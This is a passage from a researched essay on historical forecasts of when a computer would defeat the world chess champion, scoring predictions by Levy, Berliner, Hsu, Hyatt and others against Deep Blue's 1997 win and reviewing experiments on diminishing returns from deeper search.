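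The earlier date, 1994, is better supported. Whitley worked from Levy's own book four years before the outcome was known, while Levy relied on his memory after the match had made 1997 famous. Whitley could have misread the graph, and Levy may have distinguished between the year when a program would reach the champion's rating and the year when it would win a match. The wait from June 1986 was 10.9 years, so the forecast scores well either way, with −0.4 if the year was 1994 and 0 if it was 1997.

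A straight line through these ratings could not have fixed the date to within three years anyway. Kasparov's record rating in 1990 was about 2900 on the American scale. A line from Mac Hack's 1239 in January 1967 to Belle's 2250 in October 1983 rises 60 points a year and reaches that level in 1994. If we start instead from the 1523 that Mac Hack's author remembered, and date it to the end of 1967, the line rises 46 points a year and reaches 2900 late in 1997. These match the two years in dispute only by coincidence, but changing one early rating moves the answer by as much as the two accounts of Levy's forecast differ.

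Levy doesn't seem to have trusted the line on his own graph. In 1989 he predicted that a program would be able to beat the champion in 2014, which scores +1.6. Even shortly before the 1997 match, he doubted that Deep Blue could win. He estimated that the machine had been 150 to 200 points weaker than Kasparov in their February 1996 match, and he didn't think IBM could make up the difference in fifteen months. He told the museum that years of hearing overly optimistic predictions had conditioned him to expect less progress. That experience had served him well when he was betting against the programmers, but it made his forecasts of a computer victory less accurate than the line on his graph.

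### The survey at Edmonton

In the largest survey on the question, Levy predicted 2014. The survey took place in May 1989 at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada, where 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Levy and Newborn printed the answers in their book, and Whitley summarized them in 1993. The mean of the answers that named a year was 2005. Whitley thought the median was 2000.

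Deep Blue won almost exactly eight years after the survey. The mean answer implied a wait of 16 years, which scores +1.0, and the median implied 11 years, which scores +0.5. The median is the better measure of what the group believed, because a few very late answers can pull up the mean.

Whitley named five of the respondents. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Thought team said 1994 (−0.7), and Larry Kaufman, a strong player who also worked on programs, said 1995 (−0.4). Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote Cray Blitz, said 2000 (+0.5). Levy said 2014, and David Cahlander said it would never happen. Levy counts as a practitioner here because by then he ran a business that developed chess programs. Five answers out of 43 are too few to show whether the programmers or the players did better, and Whitley may have picked these five because the people were well known or their answers extreme.

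The median forecast in 1989 was 2000, the same year as the most common guess in 1982, although programs had advanced from about master to grandmaster strength in between. The two forecasts were consistent, because people who expected programs to need 18 years in 1982 should have expected them to need 11 more in 1989 if progress was on schedule. Progress was slightly ahead of schedule.

### The rush of optimism after Larsen's defeat

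People who spoke to journalists around that time gave much earlier dates. Deep Thought's victory over Bent Larsen in November 1988 had made headlines, and reporters wanted to know when a computer would beat Kasparov. In January 1989 Hans Berliner, who had built Hitech, told Dominic Lawson of the Spectator that a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov in about three years. He was sorry about this prospect, because chess players were just beginning to make a decent living. The actual wait was 8.3 years, so Berliner scores −1.5.

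Lawson (1989), in *The Pentagon Plays Chess*, described Berliner as the head of the Deep Thought project, but the machine's designers wrote that the university faculty who worked on computer chess had no connection with their team. Berliner was therefore predicting his rivals' success, and he had little to gain by exaggerating their chances, except perhaps attention for the field.

Levy told Lawson he would happily bet £100,000 that Berliner was wrong, and added that Berliner would be "too chicken" to accept. Nigel Short, whom Lawson called the third-strongest player in the world, was more alarmed and wondered whether he should look for a second career. He felt better after seeing a half-hour game in which Lawson, a former county player, built a winning position against Deep Thought before running short of time and losing.

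Berliner's forecast soon changed in the retelling. By March, Keene (1989) reported in *Computer slayer* that Berliner had predicted computers would overtake the champion within four years, which would improve his score to −1.0. Rocks, a chess columnist in New Zealand, kept the figure at three years in *'Deep Thought' in chess*. He added that the programmers' predictions had been "wildly optimistic", but that every chess writer who said "never" had also turned out to be wrong. That was a fair summary of the record up to then, though Rocks didn't offer a date of his own.

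Optimism about computer chess persisted after Kasparov easily won both games of an exhibition match against the computer Deep Thought in October 1989. A few months later, COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported the result along with a prediction by Jim Adams of the ACM that a computer would be world champion within four years (−0.9).

In the same year, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted 1998 in his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. Like Levy in 1986, he extrapolated the trend in ratings. His error is +0.2, the smallest of any outsider's.

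### The forecast from Deep Thought's designers

In October 1990, Deep Thought's designers published *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), which described plans for a machine with 1,000 chess chips that would examine a billion positions a second, more than 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought.

They estimated the new machine's strength from two observations. Each extra ply of search multiplied the work by about six, and each ply had so far added about 200 rating points. Six to the fourth power is 1,296, so a thousandfold increase in speed would add a little under four plies, or nearly 800 points. Deep Thought had been performing at about 2600, so the new machine should play at about 3400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's record. By the Elo formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95%.

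The designers expected the machine to play its first game in 1992. They thought its speed alone would let it seriously challenge the champion, and that with other improvements it would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Scored as a two-year forecast, this is off by −1.7. That score is a little harsh, because "perhaps as soon as" suggests the earliest plausible date rather than the most likely one. Hsu had been more cautious at Edmonton, before IBM hired him and two of his colleagues to build the machine.

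Most of the error in the predicted date came from the engineering. The machine that beat Kasparov arrived five years late, with 480 processors, and searched 200 million positions a second. But the designers also seem to have overestimated how strong a machine of a given speed would be. Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, which by their rule should have added about 620 rating points. That would have put it 320 points above Kasparov, with an expected score of 86% in the 1997 match, but it scored 58%. Chance alone could barely explain a gap that large over six games.

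Kasparov also made a forecast about speed. The designers reported his view that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" Anatoly Karpov, the former champion, was Kasparov's challenger that year. Kasparov believed the very best players could prepare to exploit a machine's particular weaknesses. His forecast allowed more room for error than his "No way" of 1988, but it was also wrong, because Deep Blue beat him at a fifth of that speed.

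### Second thoughts

Thompson, the most cautious of the four in 1982, had changed his mind by 1990. In a preface to *Computers, Chess, and Cognition*, he wrote that the defeat of the world champion was "in sight" (Thompson, 1990). The book's editors, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, wrote that it might still take a few years to beat Kasparov.

Both editors sounded less confident the next year, in Levinson, Hsu and colleagues' *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (1991), a set of statements for a conference panel. Marsland thought it reasonable to assume that the champion would lose an informal game within ten years and a 12-game match within 25. Schaeffer believed conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". Marsland's forecast for a single game came true well within his limit,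 at the latest when Kasparov lost the first game of the 1996 match. His 25-year limit for the match was so generous that it is hard to call that forecast a success. If we treat 25 years as his best guess and Deep Blue's six-game match as close enough to the 12 games he specified, he scores +2.1.

In March 1993 Whitley put the survey question to the readers of a Usenet chess group. Matthew Phelps, who worked for a computer company, said early 1994. Paul Hsieh said 1996 or so and was willing to bet that the winner would be an improved commercial program rather than Deep Blue. Roy Eassa guessed 2003 for a match, Abhay Thorat 2008 and Don Wedding 2020. Paul Rubin said never. Hyatt also replied, and moved his estimate from 2000 to between 2010 and 2020 because he had come to doubt that programs could judge certain positions well enough.

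| Usenet reader, March 1993 | Date given for a match | Log-ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| Phelps | Early 1994 | −2.1 |
| Hsieh | 1996 or so | −0.5 |
| Eassa | 2003 | +1.3 |
| Thorat | 2008 | +1.8 |
| Hyatt | 2010–2020 | +2.4 |
| Wedding | 2020 | +2.7 |
| Rubin | Never | Infinite |

The median answer was Thorat's 2008, which was fifteen years away, but the actual wait was just over four. This poll is much weaker than the one at Edmonton because the respondents were self-selected. Whitley had also posted the Edmonton results with his question, so the guesses weren't independent of that survey or of each other.

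Several forecasters noticed that the question was ambiguous. Wedding asked whether "defeat" meant a match or a single game, and both he and Rubin gave 1996 for a single game. They had the right year, as Kasparov lost a game to Deep Blue in February 1996. Rubin answered "never" for a match because, he argued, no champion would agree to one once a champion had lost a game and everyone could see the machines getting stronger. Thorat thought a champion would play if there was enough money. Kasparov did agree to another match after his 1996 loss, and the matches were well paid, but Levy, who had helped arrange the first one, thought Kasparov was also fascinated by computer chess.

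In 1985 one reader, Steven Edwards, bet $50 that a program would reach an American rating of 2400 before the end of 1990. He won, since by his account Hitech reached it about a year early. He then went double or nothing on a program reaching world champion status by the end of 1995, either by rating or by winning a match. Taking that bet at even money made sense only if he thought the chance was at least 50%. Deep Blue's victory came sixteen months too late for him to win it.

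### How much depended on IBM?

In May 1997 Kasparov resigned the second game against Deep Blue in a position where a queen move would have given him a draw. According to Levy, he assumed that the machine would not have allowed the move if it worked. With a draw there and the same results in the other games, the match would have ended 3–3 instead of in a loss for Kasparov. In the sixth game he played two moves of a familiar opening in the wrong order, and Deep Blue replied with a piece sacrifice that was already in its library of openings. Levy blamed the mistake on Kasparov's state of mind, which the second game had badly shaken.

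The machine could also have done better in 1996. That match was level after four games, and Kasparov offered a draw in the fifth. Deep Blue's team declined, and the machine lost that game and the next. A draw would have kept the match level going into the last game.

After the 1997 match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions to see who had come close, and how close. He also compared the predictions with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and the other on the yearly gain in playing strength. He concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, along with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but did not call it the best. In 2005 he said that Kasparov had still been slightly stronger.

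The weaker side has a fair chance of winning a six-game match. If Deep Blue were 50 rating points weaker than Kasparov and half their games were drawn, it would win 18% of the games and lose 32%, and it would win a six-game match about 21% of the time. Over 20 games, its chance of winning the match would fall to about 14%. The length matters because Hyatt, who had taken part in the Edmonton survey, understood its question to be about a full title match and spoke of 20 games, while Marsland had specified 12.

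IBM's money mattered at least as much as luck. Hsu and his fellow students had built their first machine, ChipTest, from parts worth at most about $1,000, and started Deep Thought with roughly $5,000. IBM took up the project in late 1989 for the recognition that beating the champion would bring. The team then spent seven years preparing for its return match with Kasparov, according to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997). IBM also hired grandmasters to help before the 1997 match, and Newborn guessed that they had added 25 to 50 rating points. Between players of similar strength, 50 rating points add about 0.4 of a point to the expected score over six games. Deep Blue would have only drawn the match with half a point less, so the grandmasters' help may have been close to decisive.

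Without IBM, the milestone would probably have come in the next decade. Newborn pointed out that a few years later, programs running on much weaker computers than Deep Blue drew matches with Kramnik and Kasparov. Kramnik then lost to Deep Fritz in December 2006. On that evidence, IBM brought the date forward by nine and a half years at most, and perhaps by only five or six.

IBM's involvement was only partly luck for the people who had extended the trend, because the strongest programs had long depended on exceptional hardware. Chess 4.7 ran on a large Control Data machine, and Newborn recalled that Cray Blitz rose to the top when Cray's supercomputers did. Extending a line through each year's best results meant assuming that somebody would keep providing such machines. The forecast required a sponsor on IBM's scale, though not necessarily IBM, and a forecaster in 1986 could reasonably have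 doubted that one would appear.

### The scores

The table gives each forecast two scores, one for Deep Blue's victory in May 1997 and one for Kramnik's defeat in December 2006. The second score shows how accurate the forecast would have been if IBM had not built Deep Blue and no other machine had beaten the world champion in a match before Kramnik's defeat. Kasparov's 1988 forecast has only one score because it was about the first defeat of a grandmaster.

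| Forecaster | Group | Method | Date given | Error, 1997 | Error, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn, 1982 | Practitioner | Personal estimate | 5 years | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Valvo, 1982 | Expert player | Personal estimate | 10 years | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Spracklens, 1982 | Practitioners | Personal estimate | 15 years | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Thompson, 1982 | Practitioner | Personal estimate | Over 20 years | At least +0.5 | Bound held |
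| Most common guess, 1982 | Mixed | Tournament poll | About 2000 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Levy, 1986 | Practitioner | Rating trend | 1994 (or 1997) | −0.4 (or 0.0) | −1.4 (or −0.9) |
| Kasparov, 1988 | Expert player | Remark to the press | Not before 2000 | At least +3.8 | – |
| Berliner, Jan 1989 | Practitioner | Remark to the press | About 3 years | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| Hsu, May 1989 | Practitioner | Survey answer | 1994 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
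| Kaufman, May 1989 | Practitioner | Survey answer | 1995 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Hyatt, May 1989 | Practitioner | Survey answer | 2000 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Levy, May 1989 | Practitioner | Survey answer | 2014 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Cahlander, May 1989 | Not stated | Survey answer | Never | Infinite | Infinite |
| Median of 43, May 1989 | Mixed | Survey | About 2000 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Mean of 43, May 1989 | Mixed | Survey, without the nevers | 2005 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
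| Adams, Feb 1990 | Outsider | Remark to the press | Within 4 years | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Outsider | Rating trend | 1998 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Deep Thought team, Oct 1990 | Practitioners | Speed and rating per ply | Perhaps 1992 | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| Marsland, 1991 | Practitioner | Expected hardware | Within 25 years | Bound held | Bound held |
| Hyatt, March 1993 | Practitioner | Personal estimate | 2010–2020 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
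| Median of 7 readers, March 1993 | Mixed | Usenet answers | 2008 | +1.8 | +0.1 |

Measured against the 1997 date, the two forecasts based on rating trends did well, and only the Spracklens' estimate was clearly as accurate. The success of the trend forecasts should be discounted somewhat, because Levy retold his for years after it came true, and other people may have extrapolated ratings, got the date wrong and not publicized it. If the right date is 2006, both trend forecasts look too early by a factor of about two or more, depending on which year Levy really gave.

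The designers of Deep Thought, and Berliner, who was working beside them, predicted a computer victory too early, whether we measure against Deep Blue's win or Deep Fritz's. They knew better than anyone what the next machine could do in theory, and had the least reason to allow for the years it would take to make it work. The choice of date matters much more for those who doubted the machines. Levy's prediction of 2014 and Hyatt's of 2010 to 2020 look like serious misjudgements against Deep Blue's win, but quite respectable guesses against Deep Fritz's.

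The most common guess in 1982, the year 2000, holds up best against both dates. It was three years after the earlier date and seven years before the later one, a log-ratio error of at most 0.4 in either direction. The Edmonton median was also 2000 and was nearly as accurate. Neither forecast made headlines, and someone who read only the interviews with Berliner and Kasparov would hardly have known that so many people in the field expected the event around then.

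## Why did experts expect deeper search to stop helping?

Several people expected a long wait for a computer champion because they thought deeper search would soon stop helping. They agreed that programs played better when they looked further ahead, but each extra ply takes several times as much computing as the one before. If the extra plies stopped helping, programs would stall somewhere below the best humans for lack of chess knowledge, however fast computers became.

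### The price of another ply

The arithmetic is in Marsland (1991), *Computer Chess and Search*. If every position has W legal moves, a program that looks D plies ahead has to evaluate W^D final positions. With W at 35, eight plies means 2.25 trillion of them. With the best possible alpha-beta pruning, the program examines every move for one side but only one for the other, and the number drops to

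W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round D/2 up and down to a whole number. For eight plies this is 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million, which is 750,000 times fewer. But ten plies take 105 million, 35 times as many as eight. Pruning halves the exponent, and the growth is still exponential. In the early 1970s, when the best programs looked about five plies ahead, ten plies would have taken some 2,400 times as many positions.

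### Berliner and the horizon

Hans Berliner, who later built Hitech, argued that even this extra depth would not be enough. A program has to stop searching somewhere, and its evaluation ignores anything that happens after that point. Berliner named the resulting errors the horizon effect. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* uses an example from his doctoral thesis, in which White's bishop is trapped and Black's pawns are about to capture it. Any human player sees at once that the bishop is lost. A program that looks only three plies ahead can make a threat that Black has to answer. This delays the capture past the third ply, so the program counts the bishop as saved.

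Deeper search pushes the horizon farther away but doesn't remove it. In one of Marsland's examples, a bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal, and Black can block it with one pawn after another, each of which the bishop takes. After eight plies Black has lost four pawns and will still lose the queen, but a program that stops searching there may score the position as if giving up the pawns had saved her. Programmers reduced the problem with quiescence search, which follows captures at the end of each line until the position is calm. According to Marsland, every program still showed the horizon effect in 1991.

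In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) concluded from such errors that the structure of the most successful programs "cannot be extended to play Master level chess". In his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), he added that no program since Mac Hack had held a stable rating above Class C, which was just below the median for tournament players. He took five years of almost no progress as a sign that the usual design was near its limits.

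Berliner's alternative was the program CAPS-II, which used descriptions of threats and their causes to choose which moves to examine. It considered 1.5 to 3 moves per position on average and regularly looked ten plies ahead. It did well on tactical problems from books, though it failed some that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved, and Berliner admitted that it did not play good chess.

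The stagnation that Berliner described ended soon afterwards. By 1978 Chess 4.7 was playing at a rating of about 2000. Belle had the kind of structure Berliner had ruled out, but ran on faster hardware. In 1980 it convincingly beat Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that selected moves by knowledge, in a playoff for the computer world title. Marsland called this win perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. Belle received its master certificate in October 1983, ten years after Berliner's paper.

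Berliner also stopped believing that search would stall below master level. His machine Hitech generated its moves with custom chips, though its evaluation still contained a good deal of chess knowledge. By January 1989 he was predicting a machine stronger than Kasparov in about three years. That spring, at the world computer championship in Edmonton, some competitors tested their programs on an endgame position that he had used in his thesis to show why programs needed a global strategy. All of their programs solved it within 20 seconds, using brute force and a table of positions they had already searched.

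### Belle's experiments and the logarithm of speed

Ken Thompson, Belle's co-designer, measured how much each extra ply of search strengthened the program by playing copies of Belle that differed only in search depth against each other. His first published experiment, in 1982, covered depths of three to eight plies in five matches of 20 games, and each extra ply added 246 rating points on average. In the second, published in 1983, he and Joe Condon played every version from four to nine plies against every other, again in 20-game matches, and the average gain was 217 points per ply.

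The second experiment's results also hinted at a plateau. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), drawing on Levy and Newborn's book, reports a gain of about 200 points per ply between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and smaller gains above a rating of 2000 and a depth of seven plies. Thompson recalled in 2005 that the curve had to level off eventually, but that Belle was still on the steep part and he couldn't tell where it would bend. He roughly guessed at the time that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class.

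These results lead to a simple rule, which Deep Thought's designers also relied on in their 1990 forecast. Let b be the number by which an extra ply multiplies the work, and g the rating gain from that ply. A machine that is s times as fast can search log(s)/log(b) more plies in the same time, so

rating gain = g × log(s) / log(b)

If g is 200 points per ply and b is 6, doubling the speed adds 200 × 0.693/1.792, or about 77 points, and a tenfold increase adds 257. If g is 250 and b is 5.5, a doubling adds 102 points, so modest changes in the assumptions can change the forecast by a third.

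Chess enthusiasts made the same calculation. In the Usenet discussion recorded under Phelps and Whitley, Richard Title considered how much a program rated 2400 would gain from a new 100 MHz Pentium, which he took to be four times as fast as the best home computers. He reasoned that a fourfold speedup would add less than one ply of search, and that a ply added about 200 rating points, so the program would reach 2600 at most. The formula gives 2555, and both figures were well below Kasparov's rating.

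Under this rule, each additional position searched per second adds less to a program's rating, which is easy to mistake for a plateau. Going from one million positions a second to two million adds 77 points, and so does going from 100 million to 200 million. Plotted against speed on a linear scale, ratings therefore flatten from the start, even though every doubling is worth the same. Because computers kept doubling in speed, the ratings of the best programs could still rise in roughly a straight line from year to year. A real plateau would require the gain per doubling to shrink, and researchers spent the next two decades arguing about whether it did.

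### Twenty games were not enough

In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) collected the earlier experiments and found that none included enough games to answer the question. The table lists them along with his own.

| Published | Program | Difference between versions | Games per match | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | One ply, from 3 to 8 | 20 | 246 per ply |
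| 1983 | Belle | One or more plies, from 4 to 9 | 20 | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | TechMate | Thinking time | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling |
| 1990 | Hitech | One or more plies, from 4 to 9 | 16 | 195 per ply |
| 1990 | Lotech (Hitech with less knowledge) | One or more plies, from 4 to 9 | 16 | 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | Number of processors | 50 | 109 per doubling |
| 1996 | Phoenix | One ply, from 3 to 9 | 20 | 228 per ply |
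| 1997 | The Turk | One ply, from 3 to 9 | 80 | 200 per ply |
| 2000 | Fritz 6 | One ply, from 5 to 12 | 1,050 to 3,000 | 126 per ply |

If the deeper version scores 15 points out of 20, or 75%, its estimated gain is 191 rating points. The standard error of the score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), about 9.7 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from 56% to 94%, or a gain of about 40 to 480 rating points. An experiment this small could not have detected a fall from 200 points a ply to 100 or shown that the gain was constant, although readers often took the Belle results as evidence that it was. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

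Some researchers thought self-play matches were hiding the diminishing returns from deeper search. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, noted that extra plies brought shrinking gains in Othello and checkers, while in chess the deeper version kept scoring up to 80%. They argued that chess had diminishing returns too, but that programs searching nine plies or less made too many mistakes for this to show in the match scores. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, likewise called the apparently steady gains misleading.

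Some invented error rates show how this could happen. Suppose a game lasts 65 moves, about the average in Heinz's games, and a program makes a losing mistake on 10% of its moves. It will make at least one in 99.9% of its games. If deeper search halves the rate to 5%, the figure is still 96%, so both versions blunder in nearly every game and the one that blunders less usually wins. Halving the rate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the share of games with a mistake from 48% to 28%, so many games contain no losing mistake by either side and end in draws. Heinz was not convinced that the claims of Junghanns and colleagues would survive rigorous statistical testing.

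In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Monroe Newborn tested the value of deeper search without playing games. They had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies and counted how often an extra ply changed its choice of move. An extra ply that never changed the choice would be useless. Between nine and 14 plies, the choice changed in about 15% to 17% of positions, with hardly any decline. Each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so they could have missed a small decline. Heinz repeated the test with his program DarkThought and found a rate of about 15% even at 16 plies.

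A count of changed moves doesn't measure how much better the new moves are, though. A program that switches between two equally good moves adds to the count without playing any better. Researchers had to have programs play games to find out whether the changes still mattered.

### Heinz's 14,650 games

Heinz used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, and gave one side an extra ply in seven matches. Both sides used the same opening library and played each opening twice, with colours reversed. In a separate 2,500-game match between identical versions, White scored 51.4%, which suggested that the openings were fair. "Depth" means nominal depth, because Fritz searched some lines further and cut others short. The rating ranges in the table come from his standard errors.

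| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper version won | Drawn | Lost | Rating gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 146–173 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 155–183 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 124–151 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 104–133 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 90–135 |
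| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 79–123 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 63–106 |

The ranges for the two shallowest matches do not overlap with those for the four deepest, so the gain per ply really did fall. The evidence is slightly stronger than the table shows, because Heinz's formula treats every draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates the random variation when half the games are draws. In the last match, counting draws properly cuts the standard error of the score from 1.5 percentage points to 1.0.

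Most of the decline came from draws. The deeper version lost about one game in nine at every depth, but its wins fell from 56% to 36%. Excluding draws, it won about four games for every loss in the first match and exactly three in the last. Those ratios correspond to gains of about 250 and 190 rating points, a decline of a quarter, compared with almost half when draws are included. The deeper version still beat the shallower one regularly, but there was nothing for it to exploit in a growing share of games.

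Gains that shrink with depth can still add up without limit, depending on how fast they shrink. Heinz's results from seven plies on fit fairly well if each gain is 87% of the one before, in which case searching beyond 12 plies would add about 560 points in total. They fit about as well if each gain is proportional to 1/(n − 2), where n is the depth, in which case the total would grow without limit. The gains must end once play is perfect, but we can't tell from these matches where that would happen.

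Later work supports the finding that deeper search brings diminishing returns, and shows that the rate of decline varies. In 2007, Guid and Bratko of the University of Ljubljana ran three programs, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder, on more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games. They found that diminishing returns depended on how good the position was for either side and on the quality of the program's evaluation function. rebel13.nl's *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9* treats it as common knowledge that doubling a computer's speed helps less the more time the program already has to think.

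The gains in the early experiments may also have looked constant partly because the experiments covered a limited range. Althoefer (2010), in *Game Self-Play with Pure Monte-Carlo*, reported that the stronger side's advantage could be small when both versions had very few resources, high and fairly steady over a wide range, and then small again. An experiment that covered only the steady range would not show that the advantage later shrinks.

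In *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, an internet forum member named Kai estimated that doubling the thinking time added about 70 points and would add 50 in 2017. His official entry in a bet on the figure was 45. His forecast is more useful than the claim that "search is near its limits" because its number and year make it possible to check.

### Why self-play flatters the deeper version

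When a program plays a copy of itself, both versions evaluate positions the same way. If they overvalue a certain pawn structure, neither can exploit the other's error, and the difference in search depth decides the game. An opponent that evaluates positions differently can exploit the error, and searching one ply deeper may not help much against that. Self-play ratings therefore tend to exaggerate how much faster hardware helps against people or other programs.

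Against Kasparov, Deep Blue scored well below what the rule of 200 points a ply predicted, which is consistent with this. But six games are weak evidence, and self-play may not explain the whole gap, because the gains may also have shrunk with depth.

Rating lists of programs provide a larger sample. Grace examined the Swedish Chess Computer Association's 2008 switch to new test machines, which had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. After subtracting the gains that other tests suggested for the cores and the operating system, she attributed only 0 to 30 points to the doubling of processor speed. The folklore figure on chess forums was 60. Both figures are below the 77 points in the old rule, although nobody can say how much of the difference comes from self-play and how much from greater depth.

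Levy and Newborn had reached the opposite result from historical data. They found that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained 200 points with each extra ply that hardware made possible. Grace pointed out that this would mean better software had contributed nothing, which she found hard to believe. A rule like this can fit the past while crediting hardware with gains that came from software, and its forecasts will still be right as long as both keep improving as before.

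### Hyatt and the isolated pawn

Hyatt started with a good forecast and later replaced it with a worse one. On a panel in 1984, according to Marsland, he expected a computer champion at about the end of the century, and at Edmonton in 1989 he said 2000. In March 1993 he moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020, largely because of one problem that had puzzled him for a couple of years.

The problem was the isolated passed pawn. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn that can stop it from reaching the far end of the board and becoming a queen. It is isolated if no friendly pawn stands on a neighbouring file to protect it. Such a pawn can win the game or lose it, depending on how long the opponent needs to bring pieces against it and how hard it is to defend. Hyatt could usually judge which would happen, but his program could not because the outcome lay more moves ahead than it could search.

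He gave the example of a game two weeks earlier in which his program, playing Black, reached a solid position and then created an isolated passed pawn because its evaluation function rewarded one. Defending the pawn tied up its pieces, and it was lucky to draw. He had also seen a program keep a rook on the seventh rank, where rooks usually attack pawns, although there were no pawns there and the rook was needed elsewhere.

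Four years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Hyatt concluded that general rules of this kind would take programs past masters and perhaps International Masters. He did not expect them to take programs past Kasparov or Karpov unless the machine outplayed them tactically. He admitted that tactics would become nearly overwhelming if Deep Blue could search 14 plies, but he doubted that it would. He thought the programs' existing search would suffice once their knowledge was good enough.

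Part of Hyatt's argument was already out of date, because programs with crude general knowledge had passed the level at which he expected such knowledge to stop being enough. Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster in 1988. In August 1989, Marsland reports, it also won a $10,000 prize for the first program to reach an American rating of 2500, a level at which players can reasonably hope to become grandmasters.

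Hyatt's own figures also implied an earlier date. Two days after his forecast, he wrote that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 points stronger than the best programs. At 77 points per doubling of speed, programs would need 2.6 to 3.9 doublings to close that gap. If speed doubled every two years, they would catch up between 1998 and the end of 2000. Even if each doubling were worth only half as much, they would catch up between about 2003 and 2008. His forecast of 2010 to 2020 required progress to slow to between about 7 and 18 points a year, when the best programs had been gaining roughly 50. The flaw he had found was real, but it did not imply a slowdown of that size.

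### From a flaw to a ceiling

Berliner had stated the missing assumption in 1974, when he wrote that "a chess program, like a chain, hangs by its weakest link". But a weakness loses a game only if the opponent can reach a position where it matters without making a worse mistake on the way. Levy did this by keeping the position blocked. As programs searched deeper, they exploited more of the mistakes their opponents made on the way, so they lost fewer games because of the same weakness. Human champions have weaknesses too, and a program can beat them if its weaknesses hurt it less than theirs hurt them.

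Jonathan Schaeffer made a similar leap in 1991, when he wrote in his statement for Levinson and colleagues that it was still very easy to set up a position that a computer would not understand even if it became 1,000 times as fast. He was probably right about such positions, but Kasparov had to reach them during a game, and lost to a machine about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought.

Schaeffer reached the same conclusion about checkers. His program Chinook lost a championship match to Marion Tinsley in August 1992 by four wins to two, and Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that brute-force methods alone would not be enough to beat human champions. By 2000 Heinz was calling Chinook the reigning man-machine champion, but the 1993 claim is hard to refute because it concerns brute force alone, and Chinook also had databases of solved endgames.

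Marsland had been even more pessimistic about chess. At the 1984 panel he said that a computer would become the unassailed expert "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". Seven years later he expected the champion to lose a match to a computer within 25 years, and he was writing that events had discredited everyone who had declared human thought superior to mechanical methods in chess.

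Experts who predicted a plateau also assumed that the search method would stay the same. Programs of the 1990s still searched a tree with alpha-beta pruning, but they searched deeper than the formula for a uniform tree would suggest. A transposition table stores positions that the program has already searched, so it need not search them again when a different order of moves reaches them. In one ending with locked pawns, Hyatt's Cray Blitz found the right move at a depth of 18 plies and reached 33 plies after examining only four million positions, in about 65 seconds. Other techniques extended the search along forcing lines, where the horizon effect did the most damage.

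Evaluation also improved, though not always through advice from strong players. Feng-hsiung Hsu reported at the 1991 conference that several rounds of changes by chess experts had barely improved Deep Thought's play and sometimes made it worse. He proposed having people name the important features, such as isolated pawns, and using statistics from good games to set most of the weights. Before the 1997 match, his team worked on Deep Blue's chess knowledge as well as its speed. So Hyatt had reason to think that programs needed better evaluation to beat Kasparov, but he misjudged how much improvement they needed and how soon it would come.

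Ratings on equal hardware show roughly how much software alone could add. In the comparison Grace used, the best program of early 2013 was rated 256 points higher than Rybka 1.1, the best of 2006, on the same number of processors. Under the old rule, that gain would have required a computer about ten times as fast.

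## How well was progress in Go forecast before 2014?

Deeper search hardly improved Go programs, even as chess programmers argued over whether it would stop improving theirs. In 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best Go programs still needed huge handicaps against strong amateurs.

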